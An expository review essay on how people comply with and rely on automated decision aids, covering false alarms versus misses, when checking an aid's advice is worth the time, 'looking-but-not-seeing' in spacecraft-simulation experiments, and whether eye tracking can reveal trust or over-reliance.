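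Complying with the aid makes sense if it is usually right when it signals, and relying on its silence makes sense if there is usually nothing wrong when it doesn't signal. In the chocolate factory, the "faulty" verdict was right 85 times out of 100 and the "okay" verdict 35 times out of 50. More false alarms would make the "faulty" verdict less accurate and give people less reason to comply, while more misses would make the "okay" verdict less accurate and weaken the case for relying on silence.

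In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor drones in a simulation with a collision-avoidance aid. People complied more with an aid prone to misses than with one prone to false alarms, but relied more on the one prone to false alarms when it was silent. Yamani, who worked on the study, says the imperfect aids were 70% reliable and calls error rates of about 30% unrealistically high.

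Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had earlier asked whether false alarms are worse than misses, in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006). Their later work found that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance on silence, while misses reduced only reliance on silence. One possible reason is that people notice a false alarm immediately but may never find out about a miss, so Jackson and colleagues made the two errors equally noticeable. Trust then fell by a similar amount with either error, but people still behaved differently depending on the error. According to Yamani, the loss of trust helped explain the change in compliance but not the change in reliance on silence.

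Designers can usually trade misses for false alarms, or the reverse, by changing how much evidence the aid needs before it signals. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, note that target-recognition systems, such as those that look for underwater mines in sonar images, usually signal on weak evidence to avoid missing targets. This causes more false alarms and may reduce trust in the aid.

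This choice can affect where people direct their attention between signals. If an aid rarely misses anything, its user can do other work until it signals, but if it often misses things, the user has to take time from that work to watch the scene. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes student pilots who did a task resembling flight control while an aid warned them of nearby aircraft. As the aid became more prone to false alerts, they complied with it less but did better at the flying task. The study concludes that a higher rate of false alarms can be justified because misses have serious consequences, whereas Monfort and colleagues advise limiting false alarms.

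The two recommendations are for different situations. The pilots had another task to do, so they benefited from an aid they could safely ignore while it was silent. Monfort's participants had only the pictures to search, so a silent aid didn't free them to do anything else, and every false icon added to their work.

In the chocolate experiments, there was a small sign that participants relied on the absence of a box. When both the mould and the aid's verdict were "okay", they answered about 0.2 seconds sooner in the half of the experiment with boxes, although the screen looked the same in both halves. Knowing that the aid could draw a box may have made its absence more reassuring. But when the aid missed a fault, participants fixated the fault about as often with boxes available (68.4%) as without (68.9%). Müller and colleagues suggest that participants had often found the fault before any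 reassurance could shorten their search.

Misplaced boxes fit poorly into this scheme because the aid recommends both that the mould is faulty and that the fault is in the box. Participants who looked in the box, found nothing and answered "okay" had followed the aid on where to look but not on whether there was a fault. Judged by their answers alone, they would count as not complying, even though the box had cut their search short.

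## Does checking the evidence protect people from a wrong recommendation?

Checking takes time, and with a good aid most of that time is spent on recommendations that are right. People who use an aid all day can't check everything it recommends, so it helps to know which recommendations to check. It also helps to know how often checking stops people from following a wrong recommendation, because they can open all the evidence against it and still follow it.

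### When is a check worth its time?

Suppose a person will follow the aid unless a check shows that it is wrong. Checking is then worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the aid is wrong, d is the chance that the check catches the error, L is the loss that catching it avoids, and c is the effort the check takes. L and c have to be in the same unit, such as seconds of work.

People who have already formed a judgement can estimate p more accurately than the aid's overall error rate does, because they know whether the aid agrees with them. In an invented example, the aid is right 95% of the time and the person is right 80% of the time, each question has two possible answers, and their mistakes are independent. The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases.

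| | Person and aid agree | Person and aid disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Aid is right | 760 | 190 |
| Aid is wrong | 10 | 40 |
| Chance that the aid is wrong (p) | 1.3% | 17.4% |
| Value of a check | 2 s | 31 s |

In the last row, d is 0.6 and L is 300 seconds, so a check catches six errors in ten and each one caught saves five minutes of work. After a disagreement, a check saves an average of 0.174 × 0.6 × 300, or about 31 seconds of work. If a check takes 10 seconds, this person should check after disagreements and otherwise move on. Someone who sees the advice before forming a judgement knows only that it is wrong 5% of the time overall. A check saves them an average of 9 seconds of work, so by this rule they would never make one that takes 10.

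How much time a check is worth can depend heavily on the stakes. If an uncaught error meant ten hours of work instead of five minutes, it would be worth spending almost five minutes on a check even when the person and the aid agreed.

The formula leaves out the time lost when people sometimes check a correct recommendation and wrongly reject it. Suppose this happens in 1% of the checks on correct advice and also wastes 300 seconds. After an agreement, the average loss is about 3 seconds per check, which is more than the check would otherwise gain. After a disagreement, the loss makes little difference to the value of checking.

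Shared mistakes cause more trouble because the person has no way of noticing them. If the cases the aid gets wrong are also hard for the person, the person might get 60% of them wrong instead of 20%, even with both overall accuracies unchanged. The two would then agree on 30 of the aid's 50 errors, and the chance that the aid is wrong when they agree would almost triple, from 1.3% to 3.7%. The person would see only that disagreements had fallen from 23% of cases to 19%, which looks like an improvement.

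Of these quantities, d is the easiest to overestimate, because we can easily assume that anyone who looks at the evidence will see the error, which would put d close to 1. Experiments in Berlin tested that assumption.

### A check recorded click by click

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes two experiments. In the first, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system that kept oxygen, cabin pressure and three other conditions within limits. When something broke, an alarm came on, and the student had to identify the fault and order the right repair. Fourteen students worked alone, and the other 42 had an aid that diagnosed the fault. The aid came in three versions, which did different amounts of the remaining work.

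The readings that would confirm or contradict a diagnosis stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, and then remained visible for 10 seconds. The researchers could therefore log which readings each student opened before ordering a repair. Checking a diagnosis took two to four readings, and for the most complex faults the student also had to intervene in the system and see how it responded. Unlike an eye tracker, a click log can't show whether the student looked at a reading after opening it, but it does exclude accidental glances, which an eye tracker would record.

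The students with an aid knew that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and the researchers had warned them to check its diagnoses. The aid diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly and the 19th wrongly, so it was about as accurate as the invented aid above.

Eighteen of the 42 students (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the fault correctly, so it was not especially difficult.

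Seven of the 18 had skipped at least one thing they needed to check. The other 11 had opened everything they needed and still ordered the wrong repair. The checks of students who caught the error were not significantly more complete than those of students who missed it.

These figures imply that d is at most 0.69. Twenty-four students caught the error. If they all checked completely, 24 of 35 complete checks succeeded, or 69%. If some of them skipped a reading, the share is lower. So the 0.6 in the invented example is not especially pessimistic, even though these students had trained for hours and the readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis.

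In earlier experiments, incomplete checks seemed to explain more of the errors. According to Manzey and colleagues, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, which used essentially the same task, and 75% did in another experiment that year. Those who did generally had not verified the aid's diagnoses properly, and only a minority of the participants who had checked everything made the error.

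### Who slowed down?

In the 2012 experiment, students who caught the error spent longer on each reading they opened than students who missed it. The two groups had not differed in this way while the aid was still right, so the students who caught the error were not slower or more careful in general. They slowed down when the readings did not fit the diagnosis. The students who missed the error spent as long on each reading as they had when nothing was wrong.

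People therefore took extra time at least partly because they had noticed the error, and the same may be true of the physicians who looked longer at unsafe advice. Telling people to spend longer on each reading would not necessarily produce the same benefit.

Over the session, the students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary, but continued to open about 93.5% of the necessary ones. They did somewhat less of the necessary checking when it took more work, completing 97.6% of it for faults that needed only two readings and 91.1% for faults that also needed interventions.

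The students whose aid carried out the whole repair after they confirmed its diagnosis were the most likely to skip those interventions. They also identified faults in about 21 seconds, compared with 28 for the other two aided groups. An earlier experiment by Lorenz and others (2002) found instead that the most automated aid led to more checking. But that aid gave people a fixed period in which to veto its plan, so they could not save time by confirming early, and c in the formula was close to zero. This could explain the conflicting results, although Manzey and colleagues caution that differences in time pressure and strong practice effects make the earlier result hard to interpret.

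### Looking without taking in

To find out why complete checks failed, the Berlin researchers ran a second experiment with 88 engineering students, using only the most automated aid. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. The researchers then asked the student what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the student had opened and how those readings related to each other. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had already published the same data in 2010 in *Misuse of automation*, so the two papers are not separate evidence.

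This time only 11 students followed the wrong diagnosis. Perhaps the more extensive preparation helped, since students had to pass a 45-minute practical test before taking part.

- Six of the 11 had not checked everything they needed.
- Four had checked everything but could not correctly report what they had seen.
- One had checked everything, knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. He could not give a clear reason.

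Three of the four who misreported the evidence said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right. It was actually much lower than normal. The fourth could not recall how two readings compared, although he had opened both, according to the log. Of the 77 students who caught the error, only four could not recall everything they had checked.

Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". They compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view, even when looking straight at it, because their attention is elsewhere. It fits neither of the two forms of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish. The four students don't fit the weak form because they did consult the evidence, and they don't seem to have known that it contradicted the aid, as the strong form requires. Only one of the 11 students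 fit the strong form.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a general account that could explain this. They treat complacency and at least most automation bias as problems of attention, which depend on the person, the situation and the aid. Attention can fail in two ways. An operator may stop consulting some of the evidence, which leaves clicks or fixations missing from the record. Or the operator may keep consulting it out of habit without processing it, in which case the record of clicks looks complete.

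Manzey and colleagues describe a loop that could produce this habit. Each correct recommendation raises the person's trust and makes a careful check seem less necessary, so the person puts less effort into checking. Because the aid is usually right, nothing bad happens, and this encourages the person to put even less effort into the next check.

Aviation research gives the account some support. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2007 simulator study in which Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked pilots' eyes. The pilots looked at the indicator showing their flight management system's mode and still made errors about the mode. Their errors differ a little from those of the radiologists who fixated a lung nodule for a long time and then dismissed it. A nodule is ambiguous, so a radiologist can take in every detail and still misjudge it, while a mode indicator or a flow reading needs almost no interpretation.

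The second experiment does not firmly establish that the students never took in the reading, because they were questioned after they had accepted the diagnosis. A student could have briefly noticed the low nitrogen flow, accepted a diagnosis that implied a normal flow, and then remembered the flow as normal. That would be a failure of memory or reasoning rather than attention. The first experiment provides some evidence against this explanation. Students who missed the error took no longer than usual over the readings, and they probably would have taken longer if they had noticed a contradiction and had to explain it away. Inattention is therefore the more likely explanation, but the direct evidence for it comes from four people.

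### Does more looking go with better judgement?

In the Berlin experiments, the aid named a fault and the evidence was elsewhere on the screen. In image-guided surgery, people may have to check the algorithm's output itself. Software aligns a three-dimensional scan taken before the operation with flat X-rays taken during it, a step called registration. Nobody knows the true alignment during surgery, so the software can't detect its errors automatically, and a person has to judge whether its outline fits the X-ray underneath.

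Cho, Taylor and Unberath, in *Misjudging the Machine*, recruited 22 people with a background in medical imaging or image processing to judge simulated registrations. Eye tracking failed for 12 of them, often because they wore glasses or moved, which left ten. The researchers divided each image into square patches and gave more weight to patches where the outline and the X-ray matched poorly. They then added up each person's fixations using these weights:

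weighted fixation count = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

where f is the number of fixations on a patch and w is its weight. Fixations on a badly mismatched patch therefore count for more than fixations on a well-matched one. They calculated a weighted fixation duration in the same way.

People with higher weighted counts judged the alignment more accurately. When count and error were both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, moving from the lowest count to the highest was associated with an error about 0.22 smaller. The result for duration was almost identical. Accuracy was not significantly related to either of two measures of how scattered or unpredictable a person's gaze was.

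This seems to be the clearest case of more looking going with better checking, but the looking may not have caused the better checking. The weights depend on the mismatch, so unless they were rescaled for each image, a badly aligned image can produce a high score however a person looks at it. Bad alignments may also be easier to judge, so high scores and accurate judgements could occur together for that reason. Participants also saw three kinds of display: a plain outline, one with circles around possible mismatches, and one with arrows towards features that might fit better. The displays changed how much people looked and could have changed their accuracy too, but the analysis of accuracy apparently allowed only for differences between people, not between displays. Finally, a weighted count rises when someone looks more at the whole image, so the result could reflect looking longer rather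 than looking in the right places.

The relationship seems to be reversed in *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026), although the evidence is weaker than the abstract suggests. In the experiment, 25 military students commanded simulated missions to protect a convoy, using three large wall displays and a tabletop one, while an eye tracker monitored their gaze. If a commander had not looked at an important change within three seconds, such as the loss of a drone, the system drew attention to it with a message, a change of colour or a flashing box. Every commander did one mission with these cues and one without.

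Without the cues, commanders scored worse overall and spent longer looking at the bar that showed the convoy's remaining health (a median of 19.0 seconds, against 13.2 with the cues). Their fixations on the bar were also longer on average, but the number of fixations did not differ significantly. Neither did any measure for the other three areas compared. With 16 comparisons, one or even two significant differences could easily be due to chance. According to the abstract, longer and more frequent fixations on critical areas went with worse performance, but the results compare the two conditions and report no correlation between fixations and scores.

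The researchers explain the long looks as a result of poor performance. When a mission went badly, the convoy lost health more quickly, so commanders had more reason to watch the bar. The scores are also hard to interpret. The cues were associated with better scores only among commanders who had first done a mission without them, which suggests that practice contributed. And the cues showed people where to look but never recommended a wrong decision, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about catching an aid's errors.

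The two experiments give no reason to treat looking time as a general measure of how well someone is checking. In the surgical task, the mismatched patches held the evidence people needed, so more fixations on them could help. In the convoy task, the health bar showed the results of decisions the commander had already made, so looking at it for longer could not improve those decisions.

### Warnings and first-hand failures

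If people check too little, one remedy is to warn them that the aid makes mistakes. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Check the box!* with a recruiting dashboard that recommended job applicants. Some participants were given only general information about the system, some were also told that it could make errors, and some were told that they were responsible for the decision. Half of each group saw the applicants' data highly summarised, and half saw it in more detail.

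Participants who had learned about possible errors checked more intensively, but reminding participants of their responsibility had no such effect. Under the formula, the reminder should also have encouraged checking, because it should raise L, just as a warning about errors raises a person's estimate of p. Perhaps the participants already felt responsible, or perhaps they couldn't tell from a general reminder what to look for.

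Participants who checked more intensively also selected more suitable applicants, but this is a correlation, and conscientious people may both check more and choose better. The warned participants rated their own decisions more highly, but people may feel surer of a decision they have put more effort into, even if it is no better. Participants shown highly summarised data spent less time on the part of the dashboard that displayed it. Kupfer and colleagues therefore recommend showing more detail, although a summary may just take less time to read.

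Every aided student in the Berlin experiments had received a warning, but it was not enough. The second experiment tried a stronger measure, letting students see the aid fail. Half of the 88 students got a wrong diagnosis for their first fault. All 88 then got either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end. The table shows how many followed that last wrong diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
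|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20% of the students who had not seen an earlier failure made the error, compared with 5% of those who had. Manzey and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant. With so few errors, the result is borderline. An exact test on the same counts gives a probability of just under 5% that a gap this large would arise by chance.

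The students who had seen a failure also checked more. In the longer sessions, they opened 97.4% of the necessary readings while the aid was right, compared with 92.0% for the others, and they kept this up even as their trust in the aid recovered. Manzey and colleagues conclude that this lasting habit of checking made errors less likely, but the table supports that conclusion less than they suggest. Almost all the difference in errors comes from the short sessions. In the longer sessions, where the researchers compared checking, the students who checked more made two errors and the others made three. The protection from an early failure may last half an hour and then fade even though people keep opening the readings, perhaps because some of them stop taking in what they open. This is only a guess, since each group had just 22 students.

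These results seem to conflict with the abstract of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which says that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Both can be true if "prevent" means "eliminate", because two students followed the second wrong diagnosis even after seeing the first. But a fall from nine errors to two would be valuable if a larger experiment confirmed it.

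The kind of failure people experience in training also matters. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people operate a process-control simulation with an aid that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants saw the aid miss faults, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had seen misses later monitored the alarms more closely and made fewer omission errors, but they did not check the diagnoses any more thoroughly and followed wrong ones just as readily. In this experiment, 75% of the participants made a commission error. Training on missed alarms had taught people to expect missed alarms, so operators who must also catch wrong diagnoses probably need to practise on those too.

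## Can trust be read from where people look?

If eye movements showed how much people trust an aid, software could warn those who trust it too much before they act on a wrong recommendation. But researchers have interpreted long looks as a sign of distrust in some tasks and of reliance in others.

The idea that frequent checking shows distrust comes from supervision, where the automation does the work and a person watches in case it fails. A driver who trusts a self-driving car can attend to something else, so one who keeps looking up at the road presumably doesn't trust it. In a driving simulator, Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues found that drivers who reported more trust in the automation checked on it less often while they were busy with another task (*Keep Your Scanners Peeled*, 2016).

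Cao and Huang (2022), in *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, found that when people spent a larger share of their time looking at an AI's suggestion, their answers were closer to it and they said they had relied on it more.

### A puzzle with coloured blocks

Participants saw a picture of a structure made of 15 cubes in four colours. They had to work out how it would look from above or below and colour a four-by-four grid to match. The view from below was much harder. In a practice round without AI, people got 99% of the squares right from above and 49% from below.

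The AI's suggestion appeared on a second grid only after the participant had filled in four squares, correctly or not. Every correct answer had nine coloured squares, so this was about halfway. Cao and Huang wanted people to form their own opinion before seeing the suggestion.

The researchers recruited 42 people and had usable data from 35, who did ten puzzles each. They wrote the AI's suggestions at three levels of accuracy, and each participant got one level throughout. They didn't tell participants how good the AI was or whether their answers were right. After each puzzle, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had relied on the suggestion and how much they had trusted it.

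The gaze measure was the suggestion's share of the total fixation time on the suggestion, the picture and the participant's own grid. The table gives this share separately for the first and second halves of the time after the suggestion appeared.

| | High accuracy | Medium accuracy | Low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14 | 10 | 11 |
| Suggestions with an error | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
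| Squares right in the suggestions | 100% | 97.5% | 49% |
| Squares where the final answer matched the suggestion | 98% | 90% | 55% |
| Self-rated reliance | 4.68 | 3.58 | 2.53 |
| Self-rated trust | 6.19 | 4.29 | 2.30 |
| Gaze share, first half | 13% | 12% | 12% |
| Gaze share, second half | 18% | 18% | 14% |

Cao and Huang then calculated the correlation between the gaze share and each of the other measures, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

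| Correlation of gaze share with | View from above | View from below |
|---|---|---|
| Match between answer and suggestion | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Self-rated reliance | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Self-rated trust | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The paper calls the relationships with agreement and self-rated reliance strong, which overstates them. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. That share is less than 4% for agreement (0.19²) and between 9% and 14% for self-rated reliance.

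The significance tests also counted each person's five puzzles of a kind as five independent results. The opposite extreme is to assume that the five puzzles together gave no more information than one. With 35 people, chance alone would then produce a correlation of at least 0.19 in either direction, the size of the link between gaze and agreement, more than a quarter of the time. It would produce one of at least 0.37, the size of the link between gaze and self-rated reliance, only about 3% of the time. The right assumption is somewhere between these extremes, so the link with reliance is fairly believable, but the link with agreement is shaky.

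### Where trust and reliance came apart

Trust was almost four points lower on a seven-point scale for the worst AI than for the best, but the gaze share did not differ significantly. Someone who judged trust by gaze would have concluded that people trusted the three systems about equally.

Cao and Huang suggest that reliance is about how much the AI contributed to the answer, while trust has more emotional value and is about willingness to use the AI. Of the 24 participants who mentioned the AI when describing their strategy, 18 said they had solved the puzzle themselves and then compared their answer with the suggestion. Someone who does this and finds a perfect match has good reason to trust the AI, but hasn't relied on it much. That would be a more concrete explanation of why people with the perfect AI rated their trust 1.5 points higher than their reliance.

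Participants could also rely on the AI without trusting it much. One took the orientation of the structure from the suggestion but chose the colours independently, because some of the AI's colours looked wrong. People with the worst AI got 75% of the squares right on puzzles from below, compared with 49% on the practice puzzle. Cao and Huang conclude that even bad suggestions helped. They may be right, but each person did only one practice puzzle, and no group did all ten puzzles without AI.

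Agreement is a poor measure of reliance in this task, which may have weakened its correlation with gaze. As noted above, a person who never looked at the perfect AI's suggestion would still have matched nearly all of it. A person who solved every puzzle correctly would have matched the worst AI on 49% of the squares, and actual agreement was 55%. Most of that agreement could therefore have occurred without any influence from the AI.

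The correlations with trust could be misleading too. The researchers calculated them separately for the two views but not for the three levels of accuracy, and most of the variation in trust came from accuracy. Among people using the same AI, those who trusted it more could still have looked at it either more or less.

Even the link with self-rated reliance doesn't show that looking made people rely on the suggestion. Cao and Huang explain the link by the "gaze cascade", a pattern from research on preferences in which people look longer at what they like, and looking makes them like it more. A simpler explanation is that people who had decided to use the suggestion had to keep looking at it, because copying coloured squares from one grid to another takes several looks back and forth. If the AI had suggested a single word, such as "knife", one look would have been enough, and the link might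 have disappeared.

### Looking at the advice or at the evidence

Differences in the areas of interest explain much of the conflict with the driving result. Hergeth and colleagues measured how often drivers checked on the automation, whereas Cao and Huang measured looks at a recommendation. In the luggage example, an officer who doubts the aid might search the rest of the bag, while an officer who depends on it might look mainly inside the box. Both officers could have long dwell times, but in different places.

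The two results may even be the same. Cao and Huang found that more reliance went with a larger share of looking at the suggestion, which necessarily left a smaller share for the picture and the participant's own grid. Drivers who trusted the car and looked at it less were doing something similar.

Where people look doesn't always show whether they trust the aid. The intensive-care physicians looked more at the AI's recommendations when they were unsafe, but probably not because they relied on them, since they would have stopped most of the unsafe ones. And when an aid draws a box on an X-ray, the box is in the same place as the evidence for it, so an eye tracker can't tell whether someone is looking at the advice or the object.

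The link between trust and gaze depends on what a display is for, as a driving study shows. In *Investigating Shifts in Driver Attention and Trust Across Manual and Autonomous Driving* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2025), 34 people used a simulated car that could drive itself but sometimes needed them to take over. People with higher trust made more and longer fixations on the displays inside the car. They also looked at the displays sooner, especially a tablet. The relationship was clearest while the car was driving itself and during handovers.

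If a display showed drivers what the car was doing, trusting drivers were still supervising the car, but through the information it gave them. If a display had nothing to do with supervision, the finding is close to Hergeth's, since drivers looking at a tablet are not watching the road. Cai and colleagues also describe the relationship between trust and looking as nonlinear and suggest that very high trust may reduce attention to the interfaces that matter for monitoring. If looking first rises with trust and then falls, a driver with moderate trust and one with far too much could make the same number of fixations.

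A small augmented reality study separates advice from evidence most clearly. For her master's thesis, *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*, Rejc (2026) had people carry out tasks with a headset and guidance from a language model, and measured their gaze on a chat window and on a PDF document.

In her first study, 18 people worked with highly accurate guidance and 18 worked without it, and trust stayed moderate and stable. In the second study, 18 people worked with a model that made errors early on. Trust fell after those errors and then levelled off. People with higher trust followed the model more when they shouldn't have, performed worse and, according to the eye tracking, did less to verify its guidance.

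This fits the driving result, but it comes from only 18 people. In a group that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to count as significant, so a significant one is likely to overstate the true correlation. It is also unclear whether trust led people to skip the checks, or whether skipping the checks made them miss the errors and so gave them no reason to lose trust.

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking study that did not use eye tracking, had consistent results. People who trusted the AI more followed its advice more (a correlation of 0.425) and used the underlying evidence less (−0.29). They also used the AI's explanations slightly more. Distrust can lead to checking or result from it. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", while another said the AI seemed less trustworthy after they found that its decision contradicted the evidence.

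Some of the difficulty comes from inconsistent use of the word "trust". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same correlations as *Show me the evidence* but describes the questionnaire as essentially measuring "subjective reliance". The questionnaire covers beliefs and intentions, which may be why either name seems to fit. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes trust from reliance, describing trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. If experimenters use different names for the same scale, a gaze measure could correlate with "trust" in one experiment but not in the next, even if people behave the same way in both.

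### Detecting reliance before the decision

To prevent errors, it may be enough to detect whether a person is checking the aid's recommendations, regardless of how they feel about the aid. Two research groups have tried to do this while people work.

Cao, Ke and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data from the block puzzles in *Eyes are the Windows to AI Reliance*. The AI's accuracy affected how much each person's agreement and self-rated reliance varied from one puzzle to the next, but not how much their gaze share varied. They also trained statistical models to predict the final agreement and the final gaze share from what had happened so far, and reported reliable predictions from halfway through the task.

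It is hard to tell how much the gaze data contributed to the predictions. The predictors of agreement included puzzle difficulty and whether the person's early squares already matched the AI's, neither of which requires an eye tracker. Predicting a gaze share from gaze shifts is also partly circular, because both come from the same recording. The researchers chose the predictors using all the trials, including those they later tested the models on, which tends to make predictions look better than they would be on new data. The same predictors had little influence on self-rated reliance, although that was the measure most closely related to gaze in the original analysis.

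In *RelEYEance*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked people's eyes during a time-critical monitoring task, like those involved in supervising drones, in which an AI suggested alarms. They define appropriate reliance as a suitable trade-off between deciding quickly and verifying the AI's suggestions, so over-reliance means verifying too little and under-reliance means spending too much time verifying.

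The definition addresses a weakness of studies that count only correct decisions. Suppose one operator checks a correct alarm before accepting it and another accepts it without looking. Both are right, but only the first would have had much chance of catching a wrong alarm. Wu and colleagues found that gaze patterns related to verification distinguished appropriate reliance from over-reliance and under-reliance, and influenced performance. They built these patterns into a model and tested it in a second study with users. They report that the model reliably detected over- and under-reliance while people were working, and suggest using it to trigger intervention messages.

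Whether such messages would help depends on how often the model is wrong. In a hypothetical example, operators respond to 1,000 alarms and verify too little on 50 of them. A model that detects 80% of these cases would send 40 useful warnings. If it also wrongly flagged 10% of the other 950, it would send 95 false warnings. About 70% of all its warnings would then be false, and operators would soon distrust them too.

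Gaze might also fail to reveal some failures. The four Berlin students who could not report what they had seen had still opened every reading, so a model that detects signs of verification could easily have passed them. Fixation durations might help catch such cases, but someone who reads instruments quickly and well can also have short fixations.

The right amount of checking also depends on how often the aid is wrong, so a model trained with one aid could misclassify sensible behaviour with a more accurate aid as over-reliance.

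### Other reasons for a long look

Sun and colleagues call this a problem of "signal attribution". A change in gaze during a decision with AI could come from difficult evidence, the effort of interpreting the advice, conflict when the advice is misleading, or other causes they don't list. In their experiment, the relationship between gaze and people's ratings also differed between advice conditions.

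| Cause | How it can lengthen looking | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | The object is blurred, complicated or ambiguous | Other people also look longer at it without advice |
| Conflict | The advice contradicts what the person already thinks | Looking increases after disagreement, even when the advice is right |
| Unclear display | The person struggles to read the advice | Looking at the advice stays long when the person agrees with it, and falls after a redesign |
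| Interest | The object is unusual, or important for another reason | Looking is longer whatever the aid recommends |
| Copying | The person uses the advice and needs its details | Looks alternate between the advice and the person's own answer |
| Caution | The person takes care over everything | The same person looks longer on nearly every trial |
| Distrust | The person doubts the aid in general | Looking at the evidence is longer even when the advice agrees with the person and the object is easy |

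Harder block puzzles made people look at the AI's suggestion more, but did not make them trust it significantly more. People spent 17% of their looking time on the suggestion when the puzzle was shown from below, the harder view, and 13% when it was shown from above. Nearly all of the difference arose in the first half of the time after the suggestion appeared, when the shares were 17% and 9%. Agreement did not differ significantly between the views either, and the difference in self-rated reliance fell just short of significance.

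Task difficulty can also create a false link between gaze and trust. In Rejc's first study, people who reported a higher mental workload trusted the AI less. If a hard task both lowers trust and makes people look longer, trust and looking time will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

How long people look also depends on how cautious they are, which is easy to overlook because it has nothing to do with the aid. Müller and colleagues, who ran the chocolate experiments, cite research in which people put accuracy before speed, almost as a moral obligation, even when speed was better rewarded. A conscientious person may inspect a mould of chocolate for several seconds while trusting the AI completely. Because people differ in caution, it is risky to compare one person's looking time with another's.

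Short looks are no easier to interpret. In Müller and colleagues' study, people agreed slightly faster with correct "okay" verdicts when boxes were available. The researchers say this could be a sign of high trust, but they argue against over-reliance because the effect was small and people still searched for longer than in most other conditions. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier work in which people examined an AI's reasoning less when they agreed with its conclusion. Those people could have been sceptical of the AI in general but had no reason to disagree with it on that occasion. Unchanged attention is weak evidence as well, since wrong labels in the Paderborn study did not alter how people divided their attention between the two shapes.

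### An experiment that could separate them

To separate these causes, researchers would need to record participants' judgements, gaze and trust on every trial. Participants would first see the evidence alone, give an answer and rate their confidence in it. The advice would then appear in its own part of the screen, so that the eye tracker could record looks at the advice and the evidence separately. Participants would then rate their trust and make a final decision.

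The same image would have to come with right advice for some people and wrong advice for others, as in the intensive-care study. On some trials, participants would need to get a second look at the evidence without advice, to show how long they would have looked again anyway.

The researchers could then estimate how much each cause adds to looking time:

looking time = usual time + *a* × difficulty + *b* × disagreement + *c* × trust

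"Usual time" is the person's own average, which accounts for how cautious they are. Difficulty is measured by how well other people did on the same image without advice. Disagreement is 1 if the advice contradicts the initial judgement and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers would fit the equation once for looks at the evidence and once for looks at the advice, because *c* might be negative for one and positive for the other.

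An invented example shows why looking time alone can't reveal trust. Suppose a person usually looks at the evidence for 6 seconds, disagreement adds 1.5 seconds, and each point of trust on a scale from 1 to 7 subtracts 0.3 seconds. Both images are of average difficulty, so difficulty doesn't change the looking time.

| | Trusted aid contradicts the person | Distrusted aid agrees with the person |
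|---|---|---|
| Usual time | 6.0 s | 6.0 s |
| Disagreement | +1.5 s | 0 s |
| Trust | 6 points, −1.8 s | 1 point, −0.3 s |
| Looking time | 5.7 s | 5.7 s |

Looking time was 5.7 seconds with both aids, although the trust ratings were almost at opposite ends of the scale. Nobody could tell from these looking times alone which aid a person had been using.

Some earlier experiments came close to this design. The mental-rotation study by Kim, Chen and colleagues included everything except eye movements, though students rated their trust only after learning whether they had been right. Cao and Huang recorded gaze, trust and the final answer. Their participants also entered four squares before seeing the suggestion, which gave about half of an initial judgement. Cao and Huang's later analysis used those squares to predict agreement. It would be interesting to know whether people looked longer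 at the suggestion when it contradicted their first four squares, and whether that depended on how much they had trusted the AI on the previous puzzle.

It is hard to choose when to ask participants to rate their trust in the aid. If they give the rating before the final decision, the question may remind them to be careful and change where they look next. If they give it afterwards, the decision may affect the rating, because people who have just accepted a suggestion may want to say that they trusted it. Asking half the participants before and half after would at least show how much the timing matters.

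Trust also tends to fall as disagreement rises, since people soon stop trusting an aid that keeps contradicting them. To separate the two, the experiment would need an aid with a good record that sometimes contradicts people and one with a poor record that sometimes agrees with them. That requires many trials, and most of them will contain no error if wrong advice is as rare as it is with a good aid.

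Many people use an aid without first judging for themselves, so the experiment would also need a comparison group that sees the advice from the start. For that group, the researchers could only estimate disagreement with the advice, using the answers other people gave to the same image without it.
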